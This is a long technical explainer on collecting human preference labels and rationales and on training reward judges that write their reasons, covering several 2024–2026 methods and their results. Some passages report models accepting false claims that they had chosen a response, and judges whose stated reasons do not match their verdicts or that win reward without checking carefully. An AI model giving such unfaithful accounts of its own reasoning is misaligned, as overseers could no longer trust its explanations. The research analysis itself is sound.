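Some reviewers' comments show why raters disagreed. In a pilot, one worker marked a site about adopting dogs as definitely relevant. The reviewer changed this to "probably relevant" because the site was Australian and she suspected that the searcher was in the United States, though the search description did not name a country. The two workers assumed different things about what the user wanted, which their labels alone would not have shown.

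UK AISI asks whether raters should discuss their preferences before rating, and notes that discussion can have an outsize effect on a group's accuracy. Discussion lets raters who disagree about facts correct each other, but when raters hold different values, it can make their labels less independent, because one persuasive rater may influence several others. Five labels collected after a discussion may then contain less information about the population than five collected privately.

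A developer can keep both kinds of information by recording a private label first and a second label after the discussion. Labels that change when raters learn of an error were probably mistakes, while disagreements that remain after raters discuss the facts are more likely to come from values. Some raters change their labels only to fit in, so the developer should also ask them why they changed.

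### Four preference datasets

HelpSteer3 and its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, both required three to five independent raters per item. Both include written justifications, and HelpSteer3 required raters to write one or two sentences for each choice.

Processing then removes much of the disagreement from both datasets. Wang and colleagues discard an item if any rater says that neither response is valid. On the remaining items, they keep the three labels that agree most closely and average them. If those three differ by more than two points on the scale, they discard the item as too subjective or badly judged. Suppose five raters give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, where positive numbers favour the second response. The procedure keeps 2, 2 and 1, and records an overall score of 2, which doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the first response. The team reports very high agreement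 between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89) and attributes it partly to this filtering.

More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3. It kept three labels for each of 40,476 items, an average of about 19 per person. Rater identifiers would let a developer link each person's labels, but 19 labels are too few to learn much about most raters' individual tastes without pooling data from similar people.

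PRISM, by contrast, links each participant's scores, which allowed Ghafouri and colleagues to find people who had scored the same response more than once. But few people judge exactly the same item, because participants hold their own conversations with chatbots and score the responses.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which has 2,582 prompts with ten or more raters each, the largest groups per item among the four datasets. It includes written explanations for individual comparisons, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. These features make it better suited than the HelpSteer datasets to studying how opinions divide.

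### Whether the stated reason is the real one

People can confidently give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and Wu recounts that they cited differences in quality that did not exist. A developer can guard against the influence of position by randomising which response appears on the left and storing the order with the label.

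Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Later experiments also found it for moral and political attitudes, although people noticed between a third and a half of those swaps.

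Wu tested choice blindness in AI preference labelling. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some of the choices, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked for a reason. In four of the 20 trials, this response was the one they had rejected. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

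| What the reason referred to | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

Language models sorted the reasons into these categories, with some manual checking. When a reason referred to one particular response, that response was the participant's real choice in 69 cases and the substitute in 42. In one of the 42, a participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. She then praised the accuracy of the substitute, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet.

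The experiment shows how easily a form can collect a reason for the wrong response. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping both responses on the screen, with the chosen one marked, while the rater writes. The experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap happened after participants had chosen. The swap was also hard to notice, because the page showed only one response and participants had little reason to suspect that they were being deceived.

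Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models by telling each that it had preferred the response it had rejected. When the models' original explanations stayed in the conversation, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the others accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When only the label stayed, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. A developer who asks a model to supply missing reasons for human labels should therefore expect some models to write a fluent reason for either label.

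### Raters who contradict themselves

A reason can't explain a preference that the rater doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people with no opinion on the question, and that others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which someone scored the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

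These classifications depend on how the researchers judged the content. The researchers counted changing scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because they saw no plausible basis for having a preference about it. The 44 cases were also selected for their inconsistency, so they cannot show what proportion of all ratings are non-attitudes.

The team's other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

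#### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

In the paper's main result, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The team measured inconsistency without using repeated items. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random.

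A high value on this measure can mean that a rater is careful. Suppose one person considers every prompt about privacy dangerous, while another thinks some are innocent questions and others are attempts at stalking. The second person's ratings vary more within the theme, although she might give the same ratings a month later.

The half of the raters who scored as more consistent rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. If the halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall average by only about 6.5 points, though the paper presents the full 13 points as the shift in the average from filtering.

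The team simulated panels of five raters to see how rater consistency affects verdicts. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of the raters reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Choosing a random half would also change some borderline verdicts, so not all of these changes are due to consistency.

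The result still matters because, if consistent raters also tend to be stricter, a developer who removes inconsistent raters also removes permissive ones, and the rater share moves towards the views of those who remain. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model. Repeating identical items would identify unreliable raters better, and the developer should check how any exclusions change the mix of opinions.

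### What an imperfect reason can still predict

A reason can be useful to a preference model even if it did not cause the choice. It is enough that raters who give different reasons go on to make different choices. For example, a rater might choose response A because it was on the left, then say she chose it because it was shorter. If she gave that reason because she generally likes short answers, it still helps predict her next choice.

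The brevity example, in which 60% of raters choose the long response 10% of the time and the rest choose it half the time, shows how much information can survive. Suppose half of all answers are genuine and the other half are drawn at random from the whole population's answers, label and reason together. The chance that a rater's next genuine choice is the long response is then:

- 26% if we know nothing about her
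- 23% if we know that she chose A last time
- 19% if we also know that she wrote "it is short"

So the reason adds information beyond the label even when half the answers are random. If all the answers were genuine, the last figure would fall to 12%.

In Wu's experiment, about a third of the reasons on swapped trials still referred to the response the person had originally chosen, so they contained some information about that choice. The experiment did not test whether those reasons predicted later choices. Roughly another third were too vague to help, such as "good response, I like it", which anyone could have written.

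Giving a reason may also change later preferences. Wu cites studies in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices, and in which swapped answers to political questions shifted how people intended to vote. A rater who writes that she likes short answers might start choosing them to be consistent, and her reason would then predict her choices partly because she wrote it down. To test whether writing reasons changes choices, a developer could ask some raters for reasons and others only for labels, then compare the groups' choices on new items some weeks later.

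## Training a judge that writes its reasons first

Few preference datasets include written reasons, so a developer training a generative judge to reason before it gives a verdict needs another source of rationales. The judge can write its own, a second model can write them, or people can write a limited number. The main training methods use different sources, but all of them rely on the recorded label to decide which rationales are good.

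### Keeping rationales that reach the label

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, adapted a technique that other researchers had developed for questions with known answers. Their method, GenRM, has five steps:

1. Prompt a language model to compare two responses, write its reasoning and give a verdict.
2. Do this for every record in a preference dataset.
3. Keep the rationales whose verdict matches the recorded label.
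4. Train the model to reproduce the rationales and verdicts that remain.
5. Repeat with the trained model.

The fourth step minimises −log p(r|x) − log p(y|x, r), which is the rationale-first factorisation applied to rationales that the model wrote itself.

A second version also learns from the judgements that the filter rejects. It pairs a judgement that matches the label, j⁺, with one that does not, j⁻, where a judgement is a rationale together with its verdict. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

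loss = −log σ(η log [π(j⁺) / π₀(j⁺)] − η log [π(j⁻) / π₀(j⁻)])

π is again the model during training, π₀ is the model before training, and η controls how far training moves the model. The loss falls when the matching judgement becomes more likely, and the other less likely, than under π₀.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, used nearly the same loss to train a judge called Con-J. They sampled eight judgements per record, but sometimes all eight gave the same verdict, which left no contrasting pair to train on. To get a pair for any record, they also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and asked it to justify each claim.

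The table shows the accuracy of both judges against recorded labels.

| Training | GenRM, general instructions | Con-J, creative text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 53.6% |
| Imitating the matching judgements | 67.4% | 54.6% |
| Contrasting matching and non-matching judgements | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| Scalar reward model, for comparison | 73–74% | 69.4% |

Imitation made almost no difference in either project. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation mostly learns the wording its examples share, whereas the contrast shows it which details matter. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" can be correct for one record, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be correct for another.

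These scores come from models with seven or eight billion parameters and are now mainly of historical interest. The more lasting finding is that rationales helped most on unfamiliar material. Mahan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, code and logic. On similar problems, scalar models scored about 94% and the contrastive judge scored 90.2%. On reasoning problems from a different benchmark, the contrastive judge scored 87.2%, and the best trained model that wrote no rationale scored 70.8%.

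Ye and colleagues found a similar benefit when they deliberately biased the training data, for example by making the preferred answers longer. Once more than a fifth to a third of the training data was biased, training with rationales made the judge more accurate on test pairs with the opposite bias. On ordinary test pairs, a judge trained without rationales did about as well.

#### Better verdicts with less relevant reasons

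Training can make a judge's verdicts more accurate but less consistent with its stated reasons. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the rationales from versions of Con-J trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 contrasting pairs. As verdict accuracy rose, the rationales became more correct but agreed less with the verdicts that followed them.

In one example, soldiers have to lay a 2,000-metre line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three, so they need to lay 475 metres on each remaining day. Con-J correctly preferred the answer with 475, but its rationale described the other answer, with 700, as "straightforward and accurate".

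The team suspects the verdict improved faster because the labels supervise only the verdict. GPT-4o's grades are imperfect evidence, and the team excluded records on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human label. Still, the result shows that a judge can write a reason first without basing its verdict on that reason.

### What the filter does when raters disagree

Neither project measured valid disagreement. Mahan and colleagues suggest that generative judges could help align models with people whose views conflict, because the judges can model the reasons behind preferences. They did not test this, and the method's arithmetic gives reason to doubt it.

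Take the brevity example, in which 74% of raters choose the short response A and 26% choose the long response B. Suppose the judge already gives A 74% of the time. On a record labelled A, 74% of its judgements pass the filter, but on a record labelled B only 26% do. If the developer keeps every judgement that passes, A's share of the new training set is

0.74 × 0.74 / (0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26) ≈ 0.89

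A second round raises the share to 0.96. The judge's share matched the raters' at first, but the filter moved it towards a unanimous verdict. Keeping exactly one matching judgement per record would prevent this.

The contrastive loss can have the same effect. It is lowest when the quantity inside σ equals log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. If the judge starts out undecided and η is 1, it learns to choose A 74% of the time, which matches the rater share. If η is 0.1 instead, the odds in favour of A become about 35,000 to 1. The rater share is then still recoverable from the change in the model's probabilities, but not from its verdicts.

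A separate problem is that the filter checks only a rationale's conclusion, not its reasons. "A has a friendlier tone" passes as easily as "A is short" if both conclude that A is better. If the judge attributed 90% of its choices of A to tone before training, imitating the judgements that pass would leave that figure at 90%, even if no rater cared about tone. Labels alone can't correct this because they don't record why raters preferred A.

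### Showing the label to a teacher

A larger model can write the rationales instead, given the recorded label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *RationalRewards* to train a judge of generated and edited images. They derive it from a lower bound on the label's probability, which they obtain by treating the rationale as an unobserved variable.

The model in training, called the student, should give a high probability to each recorded label. Because it writes a rationale first, this probability is a sum over all the rationales it might write:

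log p(y|x) = log Σᵣ p(r|x) p(y|x, r)

This sum has too many terms to compute, so the derivation brings in the teacher's distribution q(r|x, y), the probability that the teacher writes rationale r after seeing the label, and multiplies and divides by it:

log p(y|x) = log Σᵣ q(r|x, y) × [p(r|x) p(y|x, r) / q(r|x, y)]

The sum is now an average over the teacher's rationales. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. This gives

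log p(y|x) ≥ E[log p(y|x, r)] − KL(q(r|x, y) ‖ p(r|x))

where E is the average over the teacher's rationales. The first term measures how strongly the student expects the recorded label once it has read the teacher's rationale. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it measures how unlikely the teacher's rationales are for a student that has not seen the label. A good teacher therefore writes reasons that lead to the label and that the student could have written unaided.

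In the brevity example, a student that has learned the raters' answers writes "it is short" with probability 0.44 and "it is correct" with probability 0.30. If the teacher, given a record labelled A, writes these two reasons in the same proportions as the raters who chose A, the divergence is 0.30. The first term is 0 because both reasons always lead to A, so the bound is log 0.74, or about −0.30. If the teacher always wrote "it is short", the divergence would be 0.82 and the bound would fall to −0.82.

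#### From the bound to a training procedure

The team turned the bound into three steps:

1. The teacher, a 32-billion-parameter model, sees the label and compares the two images on up to four aspects, such as faithfulness to the instruction and visual quality. For each aspect it writes a justification, scores both images and names a winner.
2. The teacher reads its rationale again without the label and says which image the rationale favours. The team keeps the rationale only if the answer matches the label, which happened about 72% of the time. This step is meant to raise the first term of the bound.
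3. The student, an 8-billion-parameter model, learns to write the remaining rationales and verdicts without seeing the label. This reduces the second term.

The team applied these steps to 80,000 preference pairs. They also had the teacher score single images, using the earlier comparison as a guide, so that the student could score single images too. The table gives the student's accuracy at predicting which of two images people prefer.

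| Test | Student before training | Teacher | Student trained by plain copying | *RationalRewards* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, new images | 59.4% | 64.1% | 57.4% | 64.2% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, edited images | 61.7% | 67.3% | 65.6% | 70.3% |
| EditReward-Bench | 51.9% | 64.2% | 56.8% | 66.2% |
| GenAI-Bench, new images | 55.1% | 66.9% | 59.3% | 69.8% |
| GenAI-Bench, edited images | 50.1% | 76.3% | 62.8% | 80.1% |

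The trained student beat its much larger teacher on every test. When the student's scores were used as the reward for training the image generator FLUX.1-dev, the generator rose from 61.0 to 70.3 on a benchmark of how well images follow instructions. It scored 66.5 when trained with the teacher's scores and 60.1 with a set of scalar rewards.

Much of the gain over plain copying may come from human labels, since the copying baseline used neither the label hints nor the filter. The team instead credits its way of producing rationales. A comparison with a student that filtered its own rationales by label, as GenRM does, would have been more informative. Mahan and colleagues had also tried rationales from a model that saw the label, with worse results. Their judge did well on data like its training set but fell below the untrained model on a broader benchmark. They suspected that the rationales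 were too unlike what the judge would write itself, a difference that the divergence term measures.

#### Reasons that no rater holds

The bound concerns only the probability of the label, so it can be as high as possible even when every reason is wrong. Suppose the teacher explains every choice of A by "a friendlier tone" and every choice of B by "more exciting to read". The student learns to write the first reason 74% of the time and the second 26%, and always gives the matching label. The bound is then log 0.74 for records labelled A and log 0.26 for those labelled B, the same as with the raters' real reasons.

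The second step of the procedure would not catch this either. The prompt in the paper's appendix gives the teacher the instruction and the whole rationale, including the named winners, but not the images. A rationale can therefore pass by restating the label without giving a reason for it, which is called label leakage. It can also pass if it describes a flaw the image does not have, although the team presents this step as a way to remove such inventions.

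The format may also misrepresent valid disagreement between raters. If a rater prefers an image only for its warmer colours, none of the four aspects fits her reason. The teacher still has to justify her label, and may claim that her preferred image follows the instruction more faithfully. The training data would then record a difference in taste as a false statement about quality. This is an inference from the prompts, because the paper's experiments compare verdicts with recorded preferences but do not compare the teacher's reasons with the raters' own.

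### Rewarding reasons that match human ones

Human rationales can supply the missing check. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures rationale consistency, the share of people's reasons that a judge also gives. In its procedure, MetaJudge, a language model splits the written reasons in HelpSteer3 into reasons that each make one specific point. The judge then lists its own reasons, and another language model pairs the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can be used only once, so a single vague complaint cannot match several specific ones.

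In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human checklist has four points, including that response A breaks the limit and never names the product. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred response B, as the raters did. o3's reasons matched three of the four points. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its statement that the advertisements were under 100 characters, neither of which was on the checklist.

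The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. On this measure, o3-mini scored nearly half as high as o3, though the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its aims. The evidence shows only that the judge and the raters gave different reasons.

#### Adding the match to the reward

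The team then used the match as a training signal. For each pair of responses, the judge writes several judgements, and training raises the probability of those whose reward is above the average for the group. The reward is

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The rationale score is the average precision of the judge's list, which is higher when matching reasons come first. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42. If the judge's first and second reasons match instead, the score is (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.50.

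| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons matched, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the verdict moved the judge's reasons away from the human ones, apparently because the judge could get the reward without checking carefully. Rewarding only the reasons produced verdicts that contradicted those reasons. Compared with rewarding only the verdict, rewarding both raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

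This comparison is fair because both versions used the same labels and training method, and it is the best evidence among these projects that human reasons contain useful information beyond the label. But the benchmarks consist largely of mathematics, code and other questions with correct answers, and the gain in matched reasons was much smaller in creative writing, at 1.4 points above the untrained model.

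#### What the merged checklist leaves out

Each HelpSteer3 checklist combines comments from several raters. The instructions for making it are to keep only points about problems or errors, drop subjective remarks and ignore conflicting statements. In one case about Margaret Thatcher, a rater praised a response for naming the right politician, but the checklist omits this because it conflicted with another rater's criticism.

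Leaving out a conflict is a reasonable precaution when it concerns a fact, as it does there. But the same rules would also remove differences in values. In the brevity example, the checklist would keep B's error but could drop the reason some raters chose B, which is that they thought the extra detail was worth it. A judge would then earn its reward by repeating only one side's case.

For creative writing, where tastes differ widely, the team collected three new annotations for each of 350 pairs and removed every pair on which the annotators disagreed. This excluded 41% of the sample and left 207 pairs for the test. The paper treats this disagreement as a matter of data quality and does not examine how much of it came from mistakes and how much from taste or values. Its scores therefore measure how well a judge recovers criticisms that annotators agree on, not how well it represents people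 who disagree.

### Making a few human reasons go further

Human rationales are expensive, so two other projects train a model to extend them to records with only a label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF) uses records with human critiques to train a second model, MetaRM, which predicts the reward a judgement would have received if a critique had been available. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a bonus for the quality of the reasoning, and a wrong verdict earns no bonus.

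MetaRM's output is a single number, which does not show the judge what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace it with a model that writes a list of key points for each pair and a verifier that marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's rationale. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the rationale's quality is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

so an incorrect point costs twice as much as a missing one. Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect give q = 6/9 ≈ 0.67. The judge receives 1 + λq for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 if it ignores the required format.

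When every sampled judgement of a pair is wrong, the judge tries again after it is given the key points and what it omitted, but not the label. The model that writes the key points is still being trained, and it receives a higher reward when its list gives higher scores to rationales that reached the recorded label than to those that did not. Developers need neither helper model after training.

The team trained on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3. They ran the competing methods themselves. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

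| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict reward only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In these runs, the earlier methods for using human reasons did no better than the verdict reward, or only slightly better. The rationale-consistency method was at a disadvantage because it needs a human reason for every record and could therefore use only 12,000 pairs. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs and still gained little.

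EnGRICH's advantage depends heavily on continuing to train the model that writes the key points. Without that training, the average for Gemma3-12B falls from 70.3% to 66.7%, which is lower than with the verdict reward alone. Removing the bonus for good reasons instead lowers the average to about 68.2%. The bonus also brings the reasons closer to human ones. With it, 17% of correct verdicts had rationales that matched at most half of the human critique's core arguments, compared with 26% without it, as graded by GPT-5.5.

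Li and colleagues do not test whether the key points cover more than one set of values. On the 48,000 pairs without critiques, the recorded label alone determines which key points earn a reward. If most labels on similar pairs favour short answers, the key points will probably come to favour them too, and a rationale for preferring a thorough answer will look incomplete. This is also an inference from the method.

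### Why separate records would not be enough

A developer could avoid merged checklists by keeping each rater's label with her own reason, but the rewards would still push the judge towards the majority view. Suppose 74% of raters choose A, and the judge gets a reward of 1 for matching a rater's label and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.74 by always choosing A and 0.26 by always choosing B, so its best policy is to always choose A and never represent the minority.

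Good reasons do not change this under EnGRICH's reward. With λ at 1, choosing B with perfect reasons earns at most 0.26 × 2 = 0.52, while choosing A with worthless reasons earns 0.74.

Multiplying the rationale and verdict scores can train the judge to choose the minority's verdict because the minority's reason is easier to guess. Suppose most raters choose A but divide equally among ten reasons, while everyone who chooses B gives the same reason. If the judge chooses A and lists all ten reasons, it scores only about 0.22 on average, because most raters' reasons appear far down the list. If it chooses B and gives the single reason, it scores 0.26.

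A different reward would correct the verdict. The judge could state a probability s that a rater chooses A and receive 1 − (s − y)², where y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if she chose B. The average reward is highest at s = 0.74. This holds even after the judge has written "it is short", because the judge's own sentence, unlike one from the rater, is not evidence about the rater.

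## Using rationales to train a model that outputs only a preference

In the brevity example, 74% of raters choose response A, but a judge that writes its reason first gives A a probability of 1 or 0 on each run. A developer can avoid this by using rationales only during training. The finished model reads the prompt and the two responses and outputs a probability for A. It can output 0.74 because its prediction does not depend on a single reason written beforehand. The drawback is that the model does not explain its prediction.

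Privileged information is data that a model has during training but not in use, and *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) counts learning from rationales as one case. The final model must not need the rationale as an input. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for reasoning problems, uses a rationale to get a better answer from the model, then trains the model to give that answer to the original prompt alone. Training with the rationale in the prompt would teach the model to rely on it. By contrast, *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) passes a generated rationale to a scalar reward model, so the score still depends on the rationale the generator writes.

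Privileged information doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) tested leading methods in many applications and found that the methods failed to transfer knowledge effectively. They also argue that gains in earlier work may have had other causes. A project therefore has to show both that its model scores higher and that the gain comes from the content of its rationales.

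### Adding the rationale to the loss

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add one term to the DPO loss. Here DPO compares the two responses themselves, not a judge's written judgements, and the language model in training supplies their scores:

s(response) = η log [π(response | prompt) / π₀(response | prompt)]

With rationales, the loss for one record becomes

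loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) − γ log π(r | x, y)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is lower when the model, given which response won, assigns a higher probability to the recorded rationale. With γ = 1, the sum is the negative logarithm of p(y|x) p(r|x, y), which is the label-first factorisation. The main experiments use γ = 2. After training, the developer can compute the preference from the scores without generating a rationale.

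Rationales affect the predicted preference only because both loss terms train the same network. Learning to explain that a response won because it kept to the required format changes how the network represents format, and the scores depend on that representation too. If labels were unlimited and covered every kind of pair, a flexible model could learn the share of raters who prefer each response from labels alone. Rationales can help when labels are scarce, or when several explanations fit the labels equally well.

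### What the theorem on saving data covers

Just and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse a model does on new records than on its training records. In simplified notation, the bounds are

with rationales: √(c (I + δ + h) / n)

without rationales: √(c (I + J) / n)

Here n is the number of records, c depends on the loss, and I is the information that the trained model holds about the labels, which the team expects to be similar in both cases. J is the further information that the label-only model holds about the prompts and responses. With rationales, two smaller quantities, h and δ, may replace J. The first limits how much the rationale varies once the label is known, and the second limits what the model retains about the texts beyond the labels and rationales. If δ + h is smaller than J, training with rationales reaches the same bound with fewer records.

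The theorem doesn't quite describe the method, because it concerns a model that predicts the label from the texts and the rationale, while the trained model has no rationale when it scores a response. The theorem also compares two upper limits on the error, and a smaller upper limit doesn't prove a smaller error.

The condition on h is a problem if rationales are meant to reveal raters' values. In the brevity example, raters who choose A write either "it is short" or "it is correct", so h is at least 0.72 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If every rater wrote only "A is better" or "B is better", h could be zero. The theorem therefore counts the difference between the two reasons for A as irrelevant detail, and favours rationales that only reveal the label.

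#### Informative, uninformative and misleading rationales

A second theorem measures how much information a rationale adds about the label, beyond the prompt and responses. It reduces each rationale to the response it supports, and uses how often that response matches the rater's choice. The table applies the paper's formula to a pair on which 74% of raters choose A.

| How often the rationale supports the chosen response | Information about the label |
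|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 bits |
| 75% | 0.15 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 25% | 0.15 bits |
| 0% | 0.83 bits |

Just and colleagues describe rationales as maximally informative at 100%, uninformative at 50% and moderately informative in between. They do not analyse rates below 50%, where the rationale is misleading. The formula gives misleading rationales the same values as informative ones, because a reader who knew that a rationale always supported the wrong response could reverse it. There is no reason to expect a model that learns to write such rationales to reverse them, so a developer cannot use this measure to tell whether a rationale will help or harm training.

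The information in a rationale also may not reach the final model. When raters validly disagree, a rationale shows which side its writer is on, which helps predict her label. But the final model has to predict the label of a rater whose rationale it has not seen.

### Experiments with good and bad rationales

The team trained language models on up to 12,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. Models wrote all the rationales. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales for its own training after being told which response had won. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers to 512 test prompts.

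On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 comparisons to reach a 60% win rate against the model it started from. With rationales, 3,000 were enough. Head to head, the model trained with rationales beat the DPO model more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

Some of this advantage may come from shorter answers. The judge had to say which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", and on Orca the average answer was 364 characters long from the model trained with rationales and 2,021 from the one trained without. Many of the generated rationales included praise for concision. But rationales also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where both models' answers had almost the same average length and one of the measures corrects for length. Rationales did not always help. Zephyr-7B, another starting model, only drew with DPO when trained on detailed rationales, though it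 won about 56% of the time when trained on general ones.

To test whether the content of the rationales matters, the team shuffled them so that each was paired with the wrong record. The resulting model lost to the model trained on the original rationales by 99% to less than 1% of comparisons. In a second test, the team reversed the meaning of each rationale, and the resulting model lost by 87% to 10%. The labels were correct in both tests, so the altered rationales harmed the model's preferences through the shared network.

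These results partly address Provodin and colleagues' concern, since adding just any text would not have produced the gain. They also show how much a bad rationale can harm the model. One possible cause is that the rationale term can be much larger than the preference term in the loss. If the model gives each word of a 50-word rationale a probability of one half, the rationale term is 2 × 50 × 0.69 ≈ 69, while the preference term starts at 0.69. A developer who follows the formula literally could therefore train mostly on the rationales.

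All of these tests evaluate the answers a model writes, not how well its scores predict human choices or match the share of raters who prefer each answer. The writer of each rationale was explaining a label they already knew, so the rationales may include reasons that no rater had.

### A label with two explanations

Suppose a person training a robot wants it to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training comparison, one robot picks up a large red box and the other a small blue one, and the person prefers the first. The labels alone don't establish whether the person chose by size or by color, but the person's reason does.

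Let the score be a weight for size if the box is large, plus a weight for colour if it is red. Three sets of weights fit the training comparisons equally well:

| Weight for size | Weight for colour | Large red preferred to small blue | Large blue preferred to small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |

More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because size and colour always change together. One remark, "because the box is larger", identifies the first row, if the person correctly reported what decided her choice. A comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would also settle the question, but the developer would first have to suspect that colour was a problem.

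### Turning a reason into a direction

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, build this idea into a method called ReCouPLe. It represents each of three things as a vector, a list of numbers of the same length:

- φ, the robot's recorded movements and surroundings, from a network that the team trains
- θ, the description of the task, from a fixed language model
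- ψ, the stated reason, from the same fixed language model

The score is the dot product φ·θ, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. To use a reason, ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the direction of ψ and a part at right angles to it:

φ_along = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

φ_across = φ − φ_along

Each part's dot product with θ gives a score, and the two scores add up to the original. For example, if φ = (2, 1), θ = (1, 1) and the reason points along (1, 0), the total score of 3 splits into 2 along the reason and 1 perpendicular to it.

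Training then applies a Bradley–Terry loss to the score along the reason alone, so that this part has to explain the label. In the strict version of ReCouPLe, a second loss pushes the squared difference between the two recordings' scores across the reason towards zero. In the box example, the first loss raises the weight for size and the second removes the weight for colour. A relaxed version only encourages the difference along the reason to be larger than the difference across it. Both versions also limit how much of the total score can lie along the reason, so that the rest doesn't vanish.

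Once trained, the model computes φ·θ from the recording and the task description. It needs no reason.

These losses don't force the direction for "larger" to measure size. The trained network could record redness along that direction and still fit every comparison in the box example. The experiments make this harder by using the same reason in tasks with opposite colours. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up and blue when the robot has to place it in a bin, so a network that recorded only redness would fail one of the tasks.

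#### Results when colours change and on a new task

The team tested the method in simulation, with program-generated labels and reasons. The table shows how often each model preferred the right recording. The second column of numbers is for a baseline that learns to predict the reason's score as an extra target but does not restrict what else can explain the label.

| Test | Labels only | Reason as an extra target | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, relaxed |
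|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube, colours swapped | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Placing a cube, colours swapped | 82.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| Picking up a cube, from images, colours swapped | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% | 43.3% |
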